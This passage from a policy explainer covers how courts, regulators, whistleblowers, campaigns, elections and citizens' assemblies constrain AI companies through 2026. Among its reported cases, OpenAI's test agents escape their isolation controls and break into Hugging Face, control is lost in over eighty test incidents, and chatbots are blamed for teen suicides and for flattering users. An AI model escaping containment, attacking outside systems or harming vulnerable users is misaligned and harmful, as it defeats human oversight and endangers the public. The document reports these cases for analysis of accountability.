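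Openness would help only groups that have someone to read the minutes. Tripling the ETUC's grant for standards work would cost another €732,000 a year, less than a tenth of what Apple declares spending on lobbying in Brussels.

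## Lawsuits, regulators and company insiders

A patient harmed by a chatbot can use existing law without waiting for new AI standards. Laws on negligence, defective products, misleading advertising, discrimination and the running of charities apply to AI companies, even though most are decades old and do not mention AI. In 2025 the California Attorney General, Rob Bonta, issued two legal advisories to make this clear to businesses and healthcare providers.

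### How a lawsuit puts pressure on a company

Suppose a woman takes twice the safe dose of a blood thinner on a chatbot's advice and spends a week in hospital. She has standing, the right to bring a case, because she was harmed. A patients' charity that has collected forty reports of dangerous doses usually lacks standing because the chatbot did not harm the charity itself. But the charity can help her find a lawyer, and its reports may show that the company knew about the fault before she fell ill.

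The plaintiff's lawyer files a complaint setting out what happened, which laws the company broke and what the plaintiff wants from the court. Journalists can usually read it the same day. The company will probably ask the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the law gives the plaintiff no claim even if everything in the complaint is true. If the judge refuses, the case moves to discovery, in which each side has to hand over relevant documents and staff may have to answer questions under oath. Most cases then settle, and a few reach a judgment.

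A company may change its conduct at any of these points. It may fix the chatbot as soon as it reads the complaint, because a second victim could argue that the company had been warned. If the judge lets the case proceed, rival companies' lawyers may advise them to fix the same fault.

Discovery in a lawsuit can produce evidence that scorecards and independent testers cannot get. In Elon Musk's suit against Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, discovery revealed that OpenAI did business with companies in which its leaders held personal stakes, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. Altman's stakes in about nine such companies were worth more than $2 billion. Charities outside the case now use this evidence, and ten state attorneys general have asked the federal financial regulator to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

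A settlement usually stops further evidence from coming out. The woman may need the money, but if she has to promise silence to get it, other patients learn nothing from her case.

### Deaths of young users

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in October 2024, after her fourteen-year-old son died by suicide. Character Technologies runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, follows the case through court records. The defendants argued that the constitutional right to free speech barred all her claims, and that the app was not a product under product liability law.

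In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She also treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design, such as an alleged lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed. Other families could use this distinction to sue over a missing safeguard without arguing about each sentence a chatbot produced. But an early order by one trial judge does not bind other courts.

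The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. On 15 October Garcia withdrew the case "with prejudice", so she cannot bring it again. The settlement terms are not in the court's records, and no judge decided the free speech question on full evidence.

Character.AI had already changed its service by then. In October 2025 it announced that it would stop users under eighteen from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Garcia's suit probably contributed, but other families were also suing, and federal regulators and members of Congress were asking questions. A year later the company filed for bankruptcy and planned to sell some of its assets to Disney for $20 million, according to Talk 650 KSTE's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026). Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*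 that the company had serious revenue problems as well as lawsuits. Anyone who sues it now has to compete with its other creditors for payment.

The parents of sixteen-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had guided their son to suicide. About five weeks later, OpenAI introduced parental controls. California Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was "encouraged" by OpenAI's response and thought the company was working urgently, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

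Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings, had also put pressure on OpenAI, writing to the company on 5 September about their "serious concerns" for children, as AP News' *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025) reported. OpenAI needed both officials to approve a change in its corporate form that autumn, so it may have cared more about their opinion than about any damages it might owe the Raines.

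By 25 October 2026, fourteen months after the Raines sued, no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or injury, according to Moen. Tech Justice Law (2026), a non-profit legal group, announced three new suits against OpenAI that month, one over the death of a fifteen-year-old.

States have also begun to sue OpenAI. Florida brought the first case in June 2026, accusing the company of marketing ChatGPT to children while hiding serious risks. Eight more attorneys general followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports long identical passages in the eight complaints, which the states filed separately but prepared with the same lawyers. Sharing the work makes a case affordable for a small state, and OpenAI still has to defend itself in eight courts.

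Unlike a grieving family, attorneys general do not have to show that they were harmed themselves, and they can demand documents before deciding whether to sue. In June 2026 a coalition of 42 of them, led by New York's Letitia James, sent OpenAI a subpoena covering its advertising, its use of health data, its treatment of minors and its models' tendency to flatter users, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition*. But most attorneys general are elected, so they are more likely to take up harm to children than an obscure fault in hiring software.

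### The fight over OpenAI's corporate form

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, and state attorneys general enforce the rule that a non-profit must use its assets for its charitable purpose. When OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would end the non-profit's control of its business, it needed approval from the attorneys general of California, where it operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. Fortune reported that OpenAI also had to finish the restructuring by the end of 2025 to secure all of a $40 billion funding round. Because delay could cost OpenAI part of that money, the two attorneys general had a strong bargaining position and were worth lobbying.

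In January 2025 a coalition of Californian charities, led by the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity, asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to intervene in OpenAI's for-profit conversion. In April it filed a petition backed by more than fifty organisations, including labour groups. The petition was a formal step that required him to respond, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025). The coalition wanted Bonta to halt the conversion until he had calculated the market value of the non-profit's assets and directed OpenAI to transfer that value to independent charities, as the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* explains.

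This had a precedent in the 1990s, when Californian non-profit health insurers could become for-profit companies only after permanently preserving their charitable assets for the public, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

Two weeks after the petition, former OpenAI employees and outside experts made a separate appeal to the attorneys general. They mainly wanted the non-profit to stay in control, because they thought a company answerable to investors would be less careful with dangerous technology. In May OpenAI agreed to this, and said it had decided after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. Companies rarely credit their critics like this, although OpenAI also benefited from appearing to listen.

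The coalition was not satisfied. Fred Blackwell, who runs the San Francisco Foundation, said the charitable assets belonged in a public trust "completely separate from any for-profit interests", according to the foundation's *News Round-Up*.

In October 2025 Bonta signed a memorandum with OpenAI, and Jennings issued a statement that she did not object to the revised plan. Their main conditions were:

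- The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps control of the company.
- Within a year, at least two of its directors, including the chair of its safety committee, do not sit on the company's board.
- The safety committee can halt the release of a model, and the company's directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' returns when they decide questions of safety.
- The company gives the Foundation technology, support and access to its staff.
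- OpenAI gives Delaware advance notice of significant changes in its governance.
- OpenAI stays in California.

WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* gives the wording of several Delaware conditions. California Attorney General Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions would ensure OpenAI used its charitable assets for their intended purpose.

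The former employees got much of what they had asked for. The coalition got neither of its main demands, which were an independent valuation and a transfer of the assets to separate charities. Instead, the Foundation holds 26 per cent of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion after the restructuring. That could pay for a great deal of charitable work, but the Foundation's wealth now depends on the success of the business it is supposed to restrain.

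Critics think the conditions left this conflict in place. The two boards still largely overlap, and Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told the Chronicle that the two bodies were tied "not just at the hips but at the ankles". About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. The coalition asked Bonta to investigate the contract, according to Russell in the Sacramento Bee. In a separate letter, it again asked him for an independent valuation, this time before OpenAI sells shares to the public, according to the Economic Security Project.

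In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026), Catherine Bracy, one of the coalition's leaders, also points to a special class of shares that would let the Foundation keep control of the company's board even if it sold its whole 26 per cent stake. The shares protect the Foundation's power from investors, but they would leave a nearly identical group of directors in charge of both organisations.

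The *OpenAI Report Card* is equally critical of the company's safety record. OpenAI removed the word "safety" from the non-profit's mission statement during the restructuring, and it has dissolved four safety teams in roughly two years, including the Preparedness team shortly before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Some of these closures came before the memorandum, so not all of them show that the conditions failed. But the memorandum requires the Foundation to give its safety committee proper staff and resources, and critics doubt that a few part-time directors can supervise a company of this size.

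The attorneys general still have reason to watch OpenAI. Delaware approved the company's restructuring and subpoenaed it a year later, after the Hugging Face break-in (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

Bonta went further on 16 November 2026 and sued both the Foundation and the company over the July break-in. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two laws that predate modern AI. One of them, California's Unfair Competition Law, forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control, when it had removed their safeguards and missed signs that agents were already escaping. By OpenAI's account, it learned of the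 attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

Bonta also calls OpenAI's testing a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a whole community shares. Lawyers have long used this claim against polluters. Here the alleged danger is to anyone with an internet-connected computer. A court can order a defendant to remove a public danger without waiting for each potential victim to suffer a loss. The claim could therefore make courts more useful against risks from unreleased models, although Bonta sued only after an attack.

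The investigation had already produced information that outsiders lacked. OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than eighty times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026). Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, but Bonta says he cannot judge because OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) gives this alleged obstruction as much prominence as the attack.

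California wants court orders to end the alleged practices, the return of any profits from them, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If the court counted eighty incidents as eighty violations, the penalties would total $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If it counted a misleading statement to each of a million users as a separate violation, they would total $5 billion. The court orders could matter more than either sum, since a judge can punish a company that ignores them.

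OpenAI had acknowledged in August that its models got past the controls meant to isolate them. It said it was building more isolated test environments, tightening internet access and adding monitoring. It also asked Governor Newsom to add shutdown controls and independent audits to SB 53, measures that campaigners had failed to secure a year earlier. OpenAI took these steps before the suit, and embarrassment over the break-in may explain them better than the threat of a penalty.

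Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter a week after filing the lawsuit. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) mentions no ruling, and his claims remain allegations until a court tests them.

### Regulators that already have powers

Other public bodies can act without going to court first. Data protection authorities can order a company to stop using personal data unlawfully. Competition authorities can examine mergers and abuses of market power. Equality bodies can take up cases of discrimination, such as software that rejects older job applicants.

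Italy's data protection authority showed in 2023 that a regulator can change an AI product within weeks. At the end of March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country. The service returned four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check. The authority could do this without an AI law because OpenAI could not ignore its order and could meet its demands quickly.

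Regulators' existing powers do not always cover AI partnerships. Britain's competition authority reviewed Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI for more than a year and concluded in March 2025 that the partnership did not qualify for investigation under the merger rules. Microsoft had great influence over OpenAI, but the authority did not find that it had gained control.

In the most recent American example, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is examining whether leading AI companies are putting consumers at risk. On 14 October 2026 it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. These demands may produce records that voluntary testers never see, but a regulator needs staff who can interpret them. Bonta's office is building its own expertise through an AI oversight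 programme, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*.

Charities can complain to regulators, which costs much less than a lawsuit. The patients' charity could send its forty reports to a consumer regulator and identify the advertisements that promised safe medical advice. The regulator can decline to investigate, but if it does investigate, it can ask the company how many other reports it has received.

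### What insiders can reveal

Regulators and courts have to know what to ask for, and often only employees can tell them. In May 2024, reporters revealed that OpenAI had made departing staff promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after the reports. In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

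The letter's signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, while many of the risks that worried them came from conduct that was not yet illegal. They asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism of safety, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. Companies could reasonably object that an employee may misjudge a danger or reveal secrets that help attackers. The letter accepted that staff should protect trade secrets, and an independent body that could receive confidential reports would reduce the need for staff to go public.

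SB 53 turned part of this into law. Since January 2026, Californian developers may not punish employees responsible for managing serious safety risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the authorities. Large developers must also offer those employees an anonymous internal channel. These rules don't cover an engineer who works on advertising and happens to see a dangerous test result. She can still use California's general whistleblower law, but that mainly covers reports of lawbreaking. In the EU, an existing whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. In 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley proposed a federal US whistleblower law for AI workers.

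Investigators can also make insiders more vulnerable. On 3 August 2026, fifteen attorneys general asked OpenAI to ensure that no employee suffered for protected whistleblowing. Alabama's subpoena grew out of that letter, but it demands the name of everyone at the company who raised a safety concern, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. An engineer who expects her name to be in a state's files may not put her next warning in writing. Alabama may simply want witnesses, and those employees could be very good ones, but it could ask for the warnings first, with the names removed, and then invite the people who wrote them to come forward.

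Legal protection also has limits. A court may eventually award a dismissed engineer her lost pay, but it cannot make another AI company hire her, and few companies build frontier models. Many employees hold shares that would lose value if their warning frightened investors. These risks make warnings more likely to come from groups, or from people who have already left.

Groups of employees can have some effect without leaking documents. Bonta's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI staff warning that rapid progress could very soon lead to an irreversible loss of control. The quoted warning includes no test results, but a regulator that can demand documents could ask OpenAI for test results before it releases its next model.

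## Public campaigns, elections and local opposition

Insiders can warn the public as well as regulators, and campaigners hope that a worried public will force a change. They expect this to happen in four steps. First, a letter, scandal or protest draws attention to a problem. Second, that attention changes people's opinions or makes them care more about the opinions they already hold. Third, politicians who ignore the issue risk losing votes, and companies risk losing customers or building permits. Fourth, a politician or company makes a different decision to avoid those losses. AI campaigners have done well at the first two steps. The last two are harder, and the clearest successes have come in local disputes over buildings.

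### Open letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

No leading developer announced such a pause, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, that July. The letter did get enormous press coverage, and the Bletchley summit followed in November, but ChatGPT had already put AI on front pages, so it is hard to know how much difference the letter made. Companies lost very little by ignoring it, and any company that paused alone would have fallen behind its rivals.

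The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, released in October 2025, goes further and calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developers could build such a system safely and controllably. Early signatories included Bengio and his fellow computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, but also Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, which makes the statement hard to dismiss as one party's project. The demand leaves open how to decide when a system counts as superintelligent and when scientists agree.

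In September 2026 Anthropic said AI was leading more than a quarter of its research and development. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*, written for the AI policy newsletter Transformer, that in the same month the leaders of all the major AI companies called for slower development and urgent federal legislation. Trump answered that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres.

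Three and a half years later, the companies' leaders were calling for something close to the 2023 demand. The letters may have made the idea respectable, but that summer's break-ins by AI agents explain the change at least as well. Calling for everyone to slow down also falls well short of slowing down. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seemed unwilling to slow down alone.

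### What people tell pollsters

Most Americans agree with the campaigners, at least in general terms. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a survey, published in October 2026, in which 64 per cent of US adults thought AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". The polling centre's own account, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), adds that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

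People rated these aims separately, so they did not have to choose between them. Someone who wants AI under human control may still object to a rule that makes her favourite chatbot worse. In a September poll cited by Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". If most of them took that risk as seriously as the risk of their house flooding, AI would probably be the main issue they voted on.

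Very few respondents said they did. The surveys around the November 2026 midterm elections used different questions, so their results appear to contradict one another.

| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena | The most important issue in deciding your vote, with a free choice of answer | Under 0.5% named AI or data centres |
| Reuters/Ipsos | The most important problem facing the country | 3% chose AI |
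| Cygnal, a Republican polling firm | What drove your vote | 1% chose AI |
| NBC exit poll | How much AI and data centres mattered to your vote | 56% called them a crucial or major factor |

The first two results come from *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports the third, and *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites the fourth.

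A woman in Ohio who blames a new data centre for her rising electricity bill might tell a pollster that her most important issue is the cost of living. If asked, she could also honestly say that data centres were a major factor. She would then be counted in the 56 per cent but not in the 1 per cent.

Voters who are worried about AI also need to know which candidate to support. Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, so many worried voters had no obvious party to vote for or against. A small group that votes on the issue can still matter in a close race. Brad Carson, who leads the safety-minded campaign network Public First, describes politics as "stitching together intense voters". Hashim and his co-authors point out that abortion and gun safety have swung elections without being most voters' main concern.

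### Money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and their investors tried to make it politically risky to support regulation. Sledge (2026) explains in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that they borrowed their method from the cryptocurrency industry. The method relies on a super PAC, a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections but can't give money to candidates. The super PAC collects a huge fund, attacks a few politicians who want tighter rules, and helps friendly ones in both parties. If the method works, most of the money can go unspent, because the threat of spending it is enough to deter other politicians from supporting regulation.

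Leading the Future, the largest industry-backed network, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the biggest donors. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later with significant backing from Anthropic, so both sides had AI industry funding.

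Their biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so if the industry network's purpose was to frighten other legislators, it achieved little.

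By early November, industry-backed super PACs had spent $27.9 million on federal races and their opponents $44.4 million, by the count Gage uses. Stan cites another tracker's total of $79 million, so these figures are approximate. The opponents include a third camp, which Gage calls AI populists. They draw on teachers' unions, Democratic donors and some AI company employees, and they mostly attack candidates they consider too friendly to the industry.

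On paper, Leading the Future did badly. By Gage's count, it lost all three competitive general-election races it picked. The most expensive was South Carolina's Senate race, where its affiliates spent about $4.8 million backing the Republican Darline Graham, whose opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". The Democrats backed by Public First won, including Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's SB 53. The populist groups boast that all eleven of their targets lost, but two of the groups targeted the same senator, so the total is ten people, nine of them Republicans.

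The Democrats gained more than forty House seats that night, and party affiliation explains most of this record better than AI does. Four of the Republicans that Public First supported lost. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, backed by the industry network, beat a Republican backed by Public First. If voters had been choosing between the two networks' views on AI, the safety-minded Republicans should have done better.

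Win rates are easy to inflate. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that the cryptocurrency network Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. An AI group could also achieve a high win rate by making small donations to likely winners.

### How much AI mattered

In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale attributes the Democratic victory to "many factors" but singles out AI as a newly prominent issue. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that voters linked to data centres. Hashim's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concludes that AI did not decide people's votes except in some local contests. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* goes further than either and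 attributes the Democrats' wins at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. WilmerHale describes what candidates talked about, which anyone can check, while Hashim asks what would have happened if they had talked about something else. Campaigns did think the subject was worth spending money on. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic advertising, and one advertisement in Montana featured Paul Christiano, the safety researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, warning of human extinction. But campaigns can be wrong about what works, and most of these messages tied AI to the cost of living or corruption, which were already hurting Republicans.

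Some of the evidence for a larger effect is weak. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member of Congress on AI and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the next morning were "boosters". But many of the Republicans who kept their seats may have been boosters too, since by Newsweek's scores the average Republican in Congress leaned towards supporting data centres. A fair test would compare boosters and sceptics from the same party in similar districts. Case studies may give better evidence. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, argues for such an effect in one New Jersey district where the Democrats' win was a surprise.

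The election can still change AI policy even if AI did not decide the outcome. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 that makes testing compulsory and requires government approval for the most powerful models. He argues that the new majority needs to make fewer compromises and that members will fear the industry's super PACs less. WilmerHale, which sells help with preparing for hearings and subpoenas, expects both and is advising companies to prepare.

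I trust the prediction about the bill less than the one about hearings. A committee chair can call a hearing without the president, but a law needs his signature or two-thirds of both houses. WilmerHale counted 55 Democratic senators, five short of the number usually needed to bring a bill to a vote and twelve short of the number needed to override a veto. Hashim thinks the defeat might persuade Trump to sign, but admits that nothing is certain with him.

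### Opposition to data centres

Local campaigners can act without waiting for Congress by opposing data centres, the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run AI models. A data centre needs land, electricity and often water, and a town council or county board may be able to refuse permission. Seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community in a May 2026 Gallup survey cited by Newsweek. People voting on a data centre can decide that question alone, without weighing it against the other issues in a Senate race.

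On 3 November, opponents of data centre development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, while Perry, Ohio, set financial and operating conditions for companies that want tax breaks. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said in Newsweek that Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning places had voted in much the same way.

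Data Center Watch, run by the AI security firm 10a Labs, estimated that local opposition blocked or delayed about $98 billion of American data center projects between late March and June 2025. Most of the $98 billion was for projects that were delayed rather than blocked. Such totals rely on developers' announcements, which include projects that might never have been built even without opposition.

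Opposition can change a project without stopping it. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a huge data centre called Project Blue, largely because it would use so much water in a desert. The developer kept the site, which is outside the city limits, and switched to a cooling system that needs far less water. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay enough for electricity that its data centres would not raise residents' bills, to replace more water than it used and to stop asking for local property tax reductions. These are gains for neighbours, but Microsoft's are still promises, which a town would be wise to put in a contract.

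None of these terms affects how AI models are run inside the data centre. A planning board can reject a data centre because of its noise, but it has no power to ask whether the models running there have passed a safety test. If one county refuses, the company can try another, perhaps a poorer one with fewer lawyers. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, warned against turning local refusals into a national ban, because some places want the investment.

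Local opposition has more effect if enough places refuse data centres at once. Hashim reported that, the day after the election, Goldman Sachs told investors to expect short-term moratoria that could affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that technology shares fell on fears of a slower build-out, so investors, at least, thought local opposition could cost the industry money.

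A shortage of computing power would probably slow AI development somewhat, but it might not make it safer. A company short of computers could keep training its next model and instead give customers slower service or cut back on the long experiments that look for dangerous behaviour. Companies could also build data centres abroad. People who want AI development to slow have reason to welcome the moratoria, but they would need a separate rule to control how companies use the computers they already have.

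### Present harms and catastrophic risk

Campaigners who agree that AI companies need restraining have often disagreed about why. The 2023 letter made this disagreement public. Within days, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers, known for an early critique of large language models, replied that AI was already causing harm, citing exploited workers, the mass taking of people's data and the concentration of power in a few companies. In their view, talk of powerful future minds distracts from the people who decide to build and sell these systems, and makes the companies look good by exaggerating what their products can do.

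People in this camp also have practical reasons. A rejected job applicant can describe what happened to her, and a court can order a remedy. Money and political attention are limited, and some of the organisations that warn of catastrophe take money from AI companies. By Gage's count, Anthropic gave $40 million to the non-profit associated with Public First, although Sledge notes that the company barred its donations from being spent on elections. An advocate for people harmed by hiring software may reasonably wonder whether a campaign funded by an AI company would ever support a rule that hurt that company.

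The other camp is concerned with how large and permanent the harm could be. Its members want governments to act before there are any victims, because nobody can compensate the victims of an engineered epidemic the way a court can compensate a job applicant, and nobody can undo a permanent loss of control over AI. They also reply that AI has improved much faster than most sceptics expected. The complaint about flattery has lost force since agents began breaking into real systems, because a product can be both oversold and dangerous.

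Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the fear that concern about catastrophic AI risks crowds out concern about present harms, using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about them, but their concern about present harms did not fall. This is reassuring about the public, but it does not show whether donors, journalists or legislators, who have to choose what to fund or work on, can attend to both.

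The two camps have had the most success together when blocking proposals. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to bar states for ten years from enforcing their own AI laws. Child protection groups, unions, civil rights organisations and AI safety groups all opposed the plan, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. Many state attorneys general and some Republican governors also objected, so the campaigners don't deserve all the credit. But that December Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

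The coalition stayed together because each group had a state law it wanted to keep, and the groups didn't have to agree on what a good federal law would contain. The UN coalitions' list of red lines also combined the two camps' concerns but has not had similar success.

The midterms produced a looser alliance between Public First and the populist group Guardrails Alliance, which were both opposing the industry's largest network in November. Its obvious weakness is that Guardrails Alliance wants to "make AI money politically toxic", while Public First is also funded by AI money. If the populists succeed completely, candidates will have to refuse help from the safety camp's richest backers.

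A federal bill in 2027 would increase tension between the camps. Nick Penniman of the political reform group Issue One has proposed a package that offers each camp something, combining product liability for people whom AI harms with an agency able to test systems before companies release them. The difficulty will come if Congress offers strong national testing in exchange for overriding state laws. Groups worried about catastrophe might accept, because a single regulator with power over the strongest models is most of what they want. Groups working on biased hiring software or children's chatbots would have good reason to refuse, because they could lose the state laws they rely on.

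## Panels and assemblies of citizens

Both sides in such a bargain would claim public support. A pollster could ask Americans whether they would give up state AI laws in return for strong national testing, but most would answer within seconds, without having heard of those laws. Frazier (2026) points out in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls indicate only broadly how people might judge particular proposals.

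Because people choose to respond to an open consultation, their answers are more considered, but they are also an unusual group. In the winter of 2025–26 France's advisory council on AI and digital technology, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, asked the public online what it should work on. According to the council's *Digital Technology is a Collective Matter*, managers and senior professionals made up 45 per cent of the 6,122 respondents, and manual workers 0.4 per cent, or about 25 people.

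A citizens' assembly is meant to avoid both problems. The organisers draw a small group by lot, match it to the population and give it several days to study a question before it recommends anything. A citizens' panel is usually a smaller version.

### From the invitation to the reply

Suppose the health ministry wants to know whether chatbots should give dosage advice. It sends letters to several thousand random addresses, so that people who would never volunteer for a committee are also invited. Those willing to take part give details such as their age and education, and the organisers draw a panel from them that resembles the country's population.

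The members then hear from doctors, developers and patients who disagree with one another. Whoever picks these witnesses has a lot of power, so careful organisers let a mixed group of advisers approve the list. Facilitators run discussions at small tables, mainly to stop confident people from doing all the talking. At the end the members draft recommendations and vote on them, and the ministry replies. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* treats acting on the results as a separate stage after the assembly ends.

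Ordinary people can judge whether privacy matters more than convenience once somebody has explained what they would have to give up for each. Panel members are not expected to design safety tests. An article in The Conversation after the Bletchley summit described the values in the summit's declaration as a "highly unstructured list" and argued that experts should not decide which of them come first.

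### Who ends up in the room

The fullest recent recruitment figures come from an assembly that met for four days in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The organisers posted 7,000 letters, and 734 people answered a questionnaire. Of those, 177 were willing to attend and 40 did, according to *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) from the EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne.

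| Group | Number | University-level education | Politically right-wing | From the canton of Vaud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the questionnaire | 734 | 44.0% | 11.2% | 17.3% |
| Volunteered | 177 | 49.2% | 6.8% | 26.6% |
| Took part | 40 | 37.5% | 8.1% | 22.5% |

Volunteers were better educated and less right-wing than the people who had only answered. The organisers varied the volunteers' chances of selection to offset this, which overcorrected the surplus of graduates and slightly narrowed the political gap. The 8.1 per cent in the last row is three people, so it needs some caution. The top row covers only the one in ten recipients who answered, not the whole population. The organisers suspect that the subject put off people who felt they knew too little about AI.

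Weighting the draw for a citizens' panel cannot correct for any characteristic the organisers leave out of the weighting. Suppose they invite 1,000 people, 400 with degrees and 600 without, and 30 per cent of each group worry about AI. Graduates volunteer twice as readily as others, and worried people twice as readily as unworried ones. If one in five worried graduates volunteers, the organisers get 24 worried and 28 unworried graduates, and 18 worried and 21 unworried people without degrees. They draw a panel of twenty, with eight graduates and twelve others, to match the population's education. But 46 per cent of the volunteers in each group are worried, so the panel will have about nine worried members instead of the six that would match the population.

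The remedy is to ask about attitudes on the form and balance the panel on those too, as the organisers of Britain's 2020 climate assembly did, though this still misses people who threw the letter away. The Swiss questionnaire asked what people thought of AI, but the centre does not list those answers among its selection criteria.

### Eleven people at Bletchley

The People's Panel on AI was much smaller. Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for the public to have a say over data and AI, recruited 11 people to reflect the wider public. They spent four days following the Bletchley summit and the AI Fringe, a programme of public events held alongside it. A group of 11 can show what people conclude after listening, but it can't statistically represent a country. If a minority makes up 5 per cent of the population, a random draw of 11 people will include none of its members 57 per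 cent of the time.

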